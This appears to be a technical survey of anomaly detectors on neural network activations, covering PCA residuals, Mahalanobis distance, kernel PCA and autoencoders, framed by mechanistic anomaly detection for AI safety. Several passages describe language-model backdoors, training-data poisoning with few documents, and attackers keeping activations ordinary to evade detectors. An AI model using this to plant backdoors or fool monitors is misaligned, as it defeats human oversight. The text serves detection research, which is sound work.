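# Reconstruction error as an anomaly score for neural network activations

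## Activations, trusted data and anomaly scores

Anomaly detection means picking out cases that do not resemble a set of normal ones. For a neural network, the comparison can use its activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the input text or image. A reconstruction-error detector learns to compress and rebuild these activations, using only inputs on which people accept the network's behaviour as normal. It flags a later input if the rebuilt activations are far from the originals. Much of the interest in these detectors comes from AI safety researchers, who want to notice when a model produces acceptable-looking output for the wrong reasons and usually have few examples of that failure to learn from.

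### From an input to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its own output to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at one layer and one token is an activation, or hidden state. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses one activation per prompt, taken at a chosen layer and the final token. One of the small models it studies has 24 layers and activations with 1,024 entries. The final token is a natural choice because these models work from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt.

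Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, took the activation at the last token of the model's answer, so that the vector reflects both the request and the response. They chose middle-to-late layers because they reasoned that features relevant to safety have formed by then and the vector has not yet become specialised for predicting the next word.

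Trusted data are the inputs on which the network's behaviour counts as normal. To fit a detector, the operator runs the network on these inputs, stores the activations, and fits a description of where the stored vectors lie. For a new input, the detector compares the network's activation with this description and returns an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the input resembles the trusted data. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If 5% of held-out trusted inputs score above the threshold, about 5% of future normal inputs will too, provided they resemble the trusted ones.

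The detector is fit without harmful examples. Chen and colleagues consider this the main advantage, since a classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones. For trusted data, Llorente-Saguer used 200 harmless prompts, while Chen and colleagues used about 206,000 examples per model. Harmful examples can still influence choices such as which layer to use. Llorente-Saguer picked the layer where the detector best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, although performance differed little between layers.

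### The diamond and the cameras

A detector of this kind could be useful merely for spotting odd inputs. A more ambitious goal dates from 2022, when Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even where nobody can check.)

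Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. People might use the predictions to choose a plan for guarding the diamond. But a plan can lead to good images without keeping the diamond safe. If someone tampers with the cameras or swaps the diamond for a fake, the predicted images will be the same as if the diamond had never moved.

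The proposed remedy starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. The normal reason for the prediction in those cases is that the diamond stays where it is, light reflects off it in the same way from one frame to the next, and the cameras record the light. When the diamond appears safe in a new case, Christiano wants to test whether the same reason still accounts for the prediction. If a robber substitutes a fake between two video frames, every pixel stays the same, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the normal reason no longer applies.

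Christiano wants to detect inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary outlier detection looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. A model can process an innocuous input abnormally or a bizarre input in its usual way. "Mechanism" here means the internal process by which a network produces its output on a given input.

In a follow-up post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC argues that activations might reveal such a difference. On the training data, the predicted camera views agree because the model predicts that the cameras will reflect a single coherent world. Under tampering, they agree because someone has designed a false scene to look coherent. A model that can predict both cases probably computes different intermediate results for each, even when the output is the same, and its activations contain those results. Jenner, Rehnberg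 and Daniels (2024) express the same hope about tampered measurements in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, but acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism.

This hope is uncertain for two reasons. First, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that an activation is a fixed function of the input, so it contains no information that the full input lacks. At best it puts the information in a form that a simple detector can use. Second, two mechanisms may not always leave distinguishable traces. ARC's worrying example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder on division by $n$. Every prime $n$ passes, but certain rare composites, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for a different reason, and the calculation does not make clear which reason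 applies. Mathematicians have since found better tests, but someone who knew only the Fermat test would have no obvious route to them. The post gives, as a guess, a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

Christiano also saw a risk of false positives. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in the trusted data. If a robber later appears and the system stops the theft with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that does not appear in the trusted data. The detector may flag this defence as well as tampering.

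ARC hoped to check each case against a formal explanation of the model's behaviour, and still works on estimating behaviour from a model's internal structure. Activation detectors use a much cruder test, checking whether the activation is statistically unusual. They assume that an unusual mechanism will make the activation unusual too. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) identifies this assumption in detectors that fit Gaussian distributions and in those that rebuild activations with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a restricted code. Both kinds of detector are vulnerable to an attacker who can produce harmful behaviour while keeping the activations ordinary.

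### Backdoors as a test case

To test a detector, researchers need a network with a second mechanism whose presence they can verify. They usually use a backdoor, which is behaviour that is trained into a model and appears only when the input contains a trigger. *BadNets* (2017) describes an early example, a US street sign classifier that identified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The classifier performed well on ordinary signs, so a standard accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor.

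In language models, the trigger may be a phrase, and the hidden behaviour may be producing gibberish or complying with requests the model would otherwise refuse. An attacker can plant this behaviour by adding poisoned documents to the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

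Christiano recommended backdoors as a clean test because the normal and triggered behaviours come from qualitatively different mechanisms and the experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger. Detection is also easier than a full search for hidden behaviour, because the detector is given the triggered input and only has to recognise it, while an auditor inspecting the model without that input has to guess what the trigger might be.

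### Measuring a detector

The commonest measure of success is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^{+} > S^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^{+} = S^{-})$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the score of an anomaly and $S^{-}$ is the score of a normal input. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold, but an operator has to choose a threshold to use a detector. The true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate measures performance at one such threshold. It is the share of anomalies the detector catches when 5% of normal inputs raise an alarm.

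The two measures can rank detectors differently. On Ministral 8B, an open-weight language model, Chen and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance (defined below) reached an AUROC of 0.892 and caught 46% of unsafe cases at a 5% false alarm rate. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the trusted data, had a lower AUROC of 0.829 but caught 69% at the same false alarm rate. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would tolerate, while the alarm threshold depends on the few normal inputs with the highest scores.

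Gao reports a more extreme case, with monitors trained on labelled examples. On a benchmark in which tool-using agents encounter planted instructions, one monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 unsafe cases at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC was calculated over single attempts, whereas Gao counted an alarm if any of ten attempts at a task exceeded the threshold. A 5% false-alarm rate per attempt grows to 40% over ten independent attempts, so staying within 5% per task requires a much stricter threshold. False alarms accumulate in the same way when a detector scores every token of a long answer.

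Rare anomalies make matters worse. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are anomalous, the share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies this formula to monitors of language models. Take a detector that catches 65% of anomalies at 5% false alarms. If normal and anomalous scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.92, which sounds excellent. With one anomaly in 1,000 inputs, a run of 100,000 inputs contains 100 anomalies, of which the detector catches 65. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs. Only about 1.3% of its flags are right.

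| Anomalies caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags per 100,000 inputs | False flags per 100,000 inputs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5% | 65 | 4,995 | 1.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

The last two rows come from a worked example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026). At a 5% false-alarm rate, catching every anomaly barely helps, but cutting false alarms helps a great deal. AUROC does not depend on how common anomalies are, so a detector with a given AUROC may be useful or may raise so many false alarms that staff would soon learn to ignore it. An operator can tolerate far more false alarms when a flag triggers a quick automatic second check than when it blocks a request.

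### Distance-based scores

The main rivals of reconstruction error measure how far an activation lies from the trusted ones. Straight-line distance from the trusted mean is the simplest version, but it treats all directions alike, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Write $a$ for the new activation, $\mu$ for the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how their entries vary together. Then

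$$d_M(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. An activation 5 units from the mean along the first axis has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5, well within normal variation. The same shift along the second axis gives a distance of 5. If the trusted activations are Gaussian, ranking inputs by this distance ranks them by how improbable their activations are.

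*Trust The Typical* (2026) compares the two distances on vectors representing 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, and Mahalanobis distance separates the groups far better. But Mahalanobis distance needs enough trusted data to estimate $\Sigma$. With 200 prompts and vectors of 1,024 entries, the trusted activations vary in at most 199 directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The operator must then adjust the matrix or restrict the distance to fewer directions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests both the full distance and a version restricted to the directions of greatest variation. The full distance gives the most weight to directions in which trusted data barely vary, so it is closely related to the PCA residual, the simplest reconstruction error.

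Johnston and colleagues also used the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted activations around the new activation with the density around its nearest trusted neighbours. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it can handle trusted data that form several separate clusters.

### Reconstruction error and its two readings

A compressor fitted to trusted data encodes an activation $a$ in a restricted code, then decodes it into an approximation $\hat{a}$. The reconstruction error, $\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert$, is the anomaly score. The code cannot represent every possible vector exactly, so the fit favours patterns that recur in trusted activations. Activations made of those patterns are reconstructed almost exactly, while those that depend on other patterns have larger errors. A high score can mean that the network reached its output by a mechanism it did not use on the trusted data, as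 in the tampering case. It can also mean that the network is working in its usual way on unfamiliar content, such as a question about tax law when the trusted data are all cooking questions. The size of the score alone does not distinguish between these explanations, and distance-based scores have the same limitation.

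## The PCA residual

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest compressor for a reconstruction-error detector. It finds the directions in which the trusted activations vary most, keeps some of them and drops the rest. The PCA residual is the length of the part of a new activation that lies in the dropped directions.

### Fitting and scoring

The operator computes the mean $\mu$ of the trusted activations and subtracts it from each one. If an activation has $d$ entries, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the centred activations has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the trusted activations in that direction. The operator keeps the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$.

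To score a new activation $a$, the detector computes the $k$ coordinates $U^{\top}(a-\mu)$, which serve as the code. Decoding them gives $\hat{a} = \mu + UU^{\top}(a-\mu)$, and the score is

$$r(a) = \lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert = \lVert (I-UU^{\top})(a-\mu)\rVert$$

The mean and the kept directions define a flat $k$-dimensional surface, and the residual is the straight-line distance from the activation to that surface. The average squared distance from the trusted activations to this surface equals the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, and no other flat surface of the same dimension has a smaller average. Fitting takes a single matrix decomposition, so once the operator has chosen a layer and a token, only $k$ remains to be set.

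### Choosing the number of directions

If $k$ is too small, the surface leaves out directions in which normal activations vary a lot. Normal inputs then have large residuals, which can hide the smaller deviations that anomalies cause. At $k=0$ the residual is the distance from the mean. If $k$ is too large, the surface passes close to the anomalies too, so the detector reconstructs them almost as accurately as normal inputs. At $k=d$ every input has a residual of zero.

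A common rule is to keep enough directions to account for a fixed share of the variance. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) apply a 99.5% threshold to a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Activations had 512 entries at both the layer nearest the output and a layer further back. The rule kept 29 directions at the layer nearest the output and 463 at the other, so the residual covers 483 directions and 49 directions respectively.

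Retained variance is a rough guide, because a direction in which normal data barely vary may reveal anomalies or contain only noise. Ndiour and colleagues instead tuned the share of variance on stand-in anomalies from a different image collection, Tiny ImageNet, which helps only if the stand-ins resemble the anomalies seen in use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used only normal images, choosing the settings under which a score best separated images the classifier labelled correctly from those it got wrong. This avoids tuning on anomalies, but predicting a classifier's mistakes on normal images is a different task from detecting anomalies.

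### How the residual relates to Mahalanobis distance

In the coordinates of the eigenvectors, both scores are simple sums. Let $c_i$ be the coordinate of $a-\mu$ along the $i$-th eigenvector and $v_i$ the matching eigenvalue, with the largest first. The covariance matrix is diagonal in these coordinates, so inverting it amounts to dividing by each variance:

$$d_M^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{c_i^2}{v_i}, \qquad r^2 = \sum_{i=k+1}^{d}c_i^2$$

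The PCA residual measures deviations in raw units and only along the discarded directions, whereas Mahalanobis distance includes every direction and scales each deviation by its standard deviation.

Suppose each trusted activation has three entries, with means of zero and variances of 100, 1 and 0.01 (standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1). The table compares the scores of three new activations.

| Activation | Standard deviations from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Residual with $k=2$ | Residual with $k=1$ |
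|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 0, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 5 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 10 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

With $k=2$, both scores rank (0, 0, 1) as the most anomalous, although it is the shortest of the three vectors. The scores differ for (0, 5, 0). If the trusted data are Gaussian, a value five standard deviations from the mean occurs less than once in a million draws, yet the residual is zero because the activation lies on the surface. The residual is zero for any activation on the surface, however far it lies along the first two directions.

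The last column shows how much the choice of $k$ matters. The first direction holds just over 99% of the variance, so a 99% rule keeps only that direction, while a 99.5% rule keeps two. With one direction kept, (0, 5, 0) has a larger residual than (0, 0, 1), although its Mahalanobis distance is smaller. Among discarded directions, a long shift along a fairly variable one adds more to the residual than a short shift along one that hardly varies.

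If all the discarded variances are close to some value $v$, the relation becomes

$$d_M^2 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{c_i^2}{v_i} + \frac{r^2}{v}$$

When $v$ is much smaller than the kept variances, a shift along a discarded direction adds far more to the residual term than an equally long shift along a kept direction adds to the sum before it. The two scores then give similar rankings, except for anomalies that are extreme only in the kept directions. The approximation is inaccurate when the discarded variances differ widely, as they often do.

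The sum over the kept directions can also be used on its own as a detector, and Johnston and colleagues tried this restricted distance on language models. This distance gives (0, 0, 1) a score of zero. Ndiour and colleagues proposed reconstruction error partly to cover such cases. They had fitted probability distributions to compressed activations and noticed that compression could remove whatever made an anomaly unusual, leaving it in the middle of the normal activations.

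### Too few trusted activations

When there are fewer trusted activations than dimensions, some of the variances $v_i$ are zero, so the formula for Mahalanobis distance divides by zero. Collecting more data does not always help. Ndiour and colleagues found that activations at the layer nearest the output of the CIFAR-10 classifier spanned only 85 of 512 dimensions, although CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

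There are two standard ways to avoid dividing by zero. One is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to every variance, replacing $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma+\lambda I$. If the trusted activations span $m$ directions, the squared distance becomes

$$d_{\lambda}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{c_i^2}{v_i+\lambda} + \frac{r^2}{\lambda}$$

where $r$ is the PCA residual with $k=m$. As $\lambda$ shrinks, the last term grows without limit for any activation that lies partly outside the span, and the ranking approaches that of the residual. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the variances, the ranking approaches that of straight-line distance from the mean. The constant may look like a numerical detail, but it decides what the score measures.

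The other way is to use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and gives the remaining directions a weight of zero:

$$d_{+}^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{c_i^2}{v_i}$$

This removes the residual from the score. Suppose the third variance in the earlier example were 0 instead of 0.01 and the operator set $\lambda=0.001$.

| Activation | Squared distance with added constant | Squared distance with pseudo-inverse |
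|---|---|---|
| (30, 0, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| (0, 5, 0) | 25 | 25 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1,000 | 0 |

Both columns are commonly called Mahalanobis distance, but the activation with the highest score in one looks perfectly typical in the other. Rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers, so software treats every eigenvalue below some cutoff as zero. A pseudo-inverse then gives an enormous weight to a direction whose eigenvalue is just above the cutoff and no weight to one whose eigenvalue is just below it.

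A reported win for "Mahalanobis distance" over PCA is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper explains how the matrix was inverted. Adding a small constant before inverting may make the two scores nearly identical, while using a pseudo-inverse may mean they use entirely different directions.

Small samples also affect the alarm threshold. The activations used for fitting lie within their own span, so at $k=m$ they all have a residual of zero. New normal inputs usually have a nonzero residual, so a threshold based on the fitting data would flag almost all of them. The operator needs held-out normal inputs to set the threshold.

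### Early results on image classifiers

Much of the evidence about the PCA residual comes from image classifiers. Researchers fit the detector to a classifier's activations on its own training images, usually at the last layer before the output. They then test whether the score separates new images of the same kind from images from other datasets, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The anomalies in these tests are therefore images chosen for their unfamiliar content. In this literature, Mahalanobis distance usually means distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes, while the PCA residual normally uses a single overall mean.

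Ndiour and colleagues compared the scores at several layers. The table gives AUROC for the CIFAR-10 classifier when the anomalies are photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Kernel PCA is a nonlinear version of PCA.

| Layer | Mahalanobis distance | PCA residual | Kernel PCA error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 0.952 | 0.967 | 0.939 |
| Further back | 0.864 | 0.485 | 0.924 |
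| Furthest back | 0.946 | 0.772 | 0.985 |

The PCA residual was the best of the three scores at one layer and slightly worse than chance at another. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, with the same house-number anomalies, it beat Mahalanobis distance at all four layers tested, by 0.016 to 0.043. With house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-10 photographs as the anomalies, it did better at two of three layers. The choice of layer often mattered more than the choice of score, and an operator without labelled anomalies would have had no direct way to tell which layers were good.

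### Activation length and two repairs

An AUROC below 0.5 means that normal images tended to have larger residuals than the anomalies. The length of the activations can produce this result. If $\theta$ is the angle between the centred activation and the surface, then

$$r(a) = \lVert a-\mu\rVert \sin\theta$$

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that the length $\lVert a-\mu\rVert$ is typically larger for normal images than for anomalous ones. Suppose a normal activation has length 20 and a tenth of that length lies off the surface, so its residual is 2. An anomaly of length 8 with a fifth of its length off the surface has a residual of 1.6, so the normal image gets the higher score even though it fits the surface better.

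Centring can add to the problem. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025, extended version) observes that when normal and anomalous activations differ in length, their means lie far apart, and subtracting the trusted mean from an anomaly distorts its projection. In an extreme case, an activation close to zero has a residual about equal to the part of $\mu$ that lies off the surface, whatever the input was. This residual may be smaller than that of a typical normal input.

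The simplest fix is to divide the error by the activation's length, giving the norm-regularised error $\lVert a-\hat{a}\rVert / \lVert a\rVert$. If centring barely changes the lengths in the example above, the scores become roughly 0.1 for the normal image and 0.2 for the anomaly, so the anomaly correctly scores higher. However, the division removes most of the signal from an anomaly whose activation is unusually long but points in a familiar direction. It also relies on anomalies producing shorter activations than normal inputs, as they usually do in image classifiers. In a network where anomalies produced longer activations, the difference in length would help the plain residual detect them.

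Kernel PCA goes further. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggested that the plain residual performs poorly because no flat surface separates normal from anomalous activations well. They proposed two versions:

- CoP scales every activation to length 1 and then runs ordinary PCA.
- CoRP scales in the same way, passes each activation through a large set of random cosine functions, and runs PCA on the outputs.

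The cosine functions make the inner product of two transformed activations approximate a Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2}$, where $x$ and $y$ are the scaled activations. The kernel is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls towards 0 with distance. A flat surface in the transformed space corresponds to a curved one in the original space, so it can follow trusted data that bend or form clusters. The idea came from a detector that measures the distance to the nearest trusted neighbours after scaling. A Gaussian kernel without the scaling performed very badly.

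The transformation also reduces computation. Standard kernel PCA needs the similarity between every pair of trusted inputs, about 1.6 trillion numbers for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. CoRP needs only the cosine outputs for each image. The extended version offers an alternative that compares each activation with a few thousand landmarks, chosen from the trusted images the classifier is least confident about.

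In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on fixed classifiers, alongside PCA, Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ scales activations to length 1 before computing the distance. The catch rates in the table are the share of anomalies detected when 5% of normal images are flagged as anomalies.

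| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 catch rate | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.748 | 30% | 0.574 | 16% |
| Kernel PCA (CoP) | 0.913 | 60% | 0.839 | 42% |
| Kernel PCA (CoRP) | 0.938 | 68% | 0.875 | 51% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.927 | 64% | 0.585 | 17% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.959 | 80% | 0.881 | 50% |

CoP is PCA on scaled activations, so comparing it with PCA shows roughly how much scaling helps. On ImageNet, AUROC rises from 0.574 to 0.839, and CoRP's curved surface adds only another 0.036. Scaling improves Mahalanobis distance by a similar amount. When both methods use scaling, Mahalanobis++ is clearly ahead of CoRP on CIFAR-10, and the two are nearly level on ImageNet. If only one of them used scaled activations, the comparison would mostly measure the effect of scaling.

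### Rankings across different networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran a much broader comparison, with 22 scores and four sets of normal images. They used two main kinds of classifier: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned. They sorted the anomalous collections into near, middle and far groups by how much their image representations in CLIP, a separate model, differed from those of the normal images. For each setting, they reported a top group made up of the best score and any others not significantly different from it.

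Two of their scores are variants of the PCA residual. The first, called PCA reconstruction error, is already divided by the activation's length. The second, called "Residual", is not divided by length and is measured from a point derived from the classifier's weights instead of from the trusted mean. It comes from ViM, a method that combines the residual with the strength of the classifier's outputs, so that an image scores high if it reconstructs badly and fits none of the known classes.

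On VGG-13, reconstruction scores seldom reached the top group. Scores based on the classifier's outputs were strongest for near anomalies, and scores based on angles or distances to decision boundaries were strongest for more distant ones. The main exception was a training method that lets the classifier abstain. With that method, the plain residual and Mahalanobis distance reached some top groups for far anomalies.

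The scores ranked very differently on the vision transformer. For near anomalies, norm-regularised PCA error, ViM and Mahalanobis++ appeared in top groups, along with several other scores. For middle anomalies, kernel PCA error was in the top group for three of the four sets of normal images. For far anomalies, the plain residual and ViM were among the best scores.

The evidence that kernel PCA error is among the best scores here is stronger than the evidence that Mahalanobis distance is not. The test did not correct for its many pairwise comparisons. With a correction, the top groups kept all their original members but grew from an average of 2.8 scores to 5.0, and Mahalanobis++ appeared in eight groups instead of two. In a separate set of 47 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the best score more often than any other, in 34% of cases, compared with 6% for the unscaled distance.

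Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link the difference between the two networks to neural collapse. In a classifier trained long enough, the activations of each class tend to converge towards a single point, and these points line up with the weights that the final layer uses to recognise each class. VGG-13 came close to this state, with a misalignment of 0.03 to 0.13 (0 is perfect alignment), while the vision transformer scored between 0.85 and 1.27. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that the transformer retains directions from pretraining that its new task does not need, and that anomalous images produce activity in those directions, which raises the reconstruction error. This explanation is tentative, because although measures of collapse correlated with the rankings, a method that used them to choose detectors worked well only between closely related convolutional networks.

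Fitting a separate surface for each class also helped. When the detector used the surface for the class the classifier had predicted, PCA error performed better in all 32 comparisons on VGG-13 and in 26 of 32 on the vision transformer. A single surface has to cover the differences between classes as well as the variation within them, so an anomaly is more likely to lie close to it. The vision transformer is the closer precedent for language models because both are pretrained on broad data. But trusted text has no ready-made classes of this kind, so researchers have had to test PCA on backdoored language models directly.

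### Learning the surface with outliers

The methods so far leave the network unchanged and fit the surface to trusted data alone. Shen and colleagues drop both restrictions. Their method, RecOE, takes a second collection of images as example outliers and learns two surfaces, one for normal activations and one for outliers, while fine-tuning the classifier. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of each group on its own surface and penalises accurate reconstruction on the other. The final score is the difference between the two squared errors:

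$$S(a) = E_{\text{in}}(a) - E_{\text{out}}(a)$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error on the normal surface and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the error on the outlier surface, with the sign set so that a high score indicates an anomaly. Because the score is a difference, an input that neither surface reconstructs well no longer gets a high score automatically. To score high, it must resemble the outliers more than the normal data.

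RecOE reached an AUROC of 0.987 on CIFAR-10, where it detected 96% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.911 on ImageNet, where it detected 64% at the same rate. Its advantage on ImageNet came from anomalies close to the normal images, where it scored 0.885 against 0.815 for Mahalanobis++. On more distant anomalies, Mahalanobis++ scored slightly higher, 0.948 against 0.936.

The second surface accounts for little of the gain, since a version trained and tested with only the normal surface reached 0.906 on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the network matters more. Learning the two surfaces with the classifier frozen gave 0.882, nearly the same as the 0.881 of Mahalanobis++, which uses no outliers. The choice of outliers also matters. When Shen and colleagues took both the normal images and the outliers from ImageNet's classes, RecOE's AUROC was 0.808, below the 0.858 of an older method that trains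 the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on outliers.

An operator who wants to monitor an existing model without altering it can use only the frozen version. That version still needs examples of possible anomalies, unlike detectors fitted only to trusted data.

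## Autoencoder reconstruction error

An autoencoder does the same job as PCA but uses a neural network instead of a flat surface, so it can fit trusted activations that lie on a curved surface or form separate groups. The same flexibility can let it reconstruct anomalies accurately, which gives them low scores.

### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

The encoder $g$ turns an activation $a$ with $d$ entries into a code $z=g(a)$ with $k$ entries. The decoder $h$ turns the code into an approximation $\hat{a}=h(z)$. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck, because $k$ is normally much smaller than $d$. Training adjusts both functions to minimise the average squared error over $n$ trusted activations:

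$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert a_i-h(g(a_i))\rVert^2$$

The anomaly score of a new activation is its squared reconstruction error. The loss has no term for activations outside the trusted data, so training does not discourage the autoencoder from reconstructing those well too.

Suppose the encoder and decoder are both linear, with $z=W(a-\mu)$ and $\hat{a}=\mu+Vz$. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, go through a result from the 1980s: at the optimum, $W=CU^{\top}$ and $V=UC^{-1}$, where the columns of $U$ are the $k$ leading principal components and $C$ is an invertible matrix. The two factors of $C$ cancel:

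$$VW=UC^{-1}CU^{\top}=UU^{\top}$$

A linear autoencoder trained to minimize squared error learns the same projection as PCA, so its reconstruction errors are identical, although its codes may be stretched or rotated. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because a chain of linear maps is itself linear. A well-trained autoencoder can therefore improve on PCA only if it is nonlinear and the trusted activations curve or cluster in a way that a flat surface cannot fit.

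As an example, suppose every trusted activation has the form $(x,0)$ or $(0,x)$, with $x$ between 4 and 6. One principal component cannot reconstruct both groups exactly, while two reconstruct every point in the plane. A nonlinear autoencoder can reconstruct both groups with a single number:

$$z=a_1-a_2,\qquad \hat{a}=(\max(z,0),\ \max(-z,0))$$

The activation $(3,3)$ has a code of 0, so the decoder returns $(0,0)$ and the error is about 4.2. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for normal data that lie on several flat surfaces through the origin. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs every point on these surfaces must also reconstruct every sum of points from different surfaces.

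### The variational version

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a mean $m_j$ and a standard deviation $s_j$ for each entry of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw with those values. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that differ from a standard Gaussian:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(m_j^2+s_j^2-1-\ln s_j^2\right)$$

The reconstruction error measures how much of the input the decoder failed to recover, while the penalty measures how unusual the code is, mainly through $\sum m_j^2$, the squared distance of its centre from the origin. The decoder can reconstruct an input well even when its code is far from the usual ones, which gives a small error and a large penalty. With suitable scaling, the sum of the two terms is an upper bound on the input's negative log probability under the model.

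The penalty makes reconstruction less precise. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, decided against variational autoencoders partly because their reconstructions tend to be blurry, which gives even normal images large errors. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on sharp photographs and found that it reconstructed blurred ones better, with a reconstruction quality of 37.0 decibels on the most strongly blurred images and 27.6 on sharp ones. Every 10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold drop in squared error, so the most strongly blurred images had roughly a ninth of the error. Over seven blur tests, the average AUROC was 0.133, far below chance.

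### Why anomalies can reconstruct well

Most of the evidence on this failure comes from autoencoders applied directly to images or measurements. The mathematics holds for any vectors, including activations, but the error rates may be different for activations.

If the code is as wide as the input, an autoencoder can copy whatever it receives. A plain autoencoder in the photograph experiment nearly did this, with a reconstruction quality of 63.0 decibels on sharp images and 62.7 on the most blurred. Its average AUROC over 16 kinds of degradation, including noise, rain and underwater haze, was 0.504, which is close to chance.

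A narrower bottleneck is the obvious remedy, but as with PCA, it can discard normal variation. Yamaç and colleagues trained autoencoders on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from MNIST and treated the other digits as anomalies. Widening the code from two numbers to nine raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893. Sparse autoencoders instead restrict capacity by allowing only a few entries of a wide code to be active at once.

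**Extrapolation.** In the two-group example, the activation $(30,0)$ is far from all the trusted data, yet its error is zero. PCA and linear autoencoders can fail in the same way. Bouman and Heskes argue that networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, often do too. Beyond the edge of the training data, no more units switch on or off, so the network becomes linear and can keep reconstructing points along the directions it has learned.

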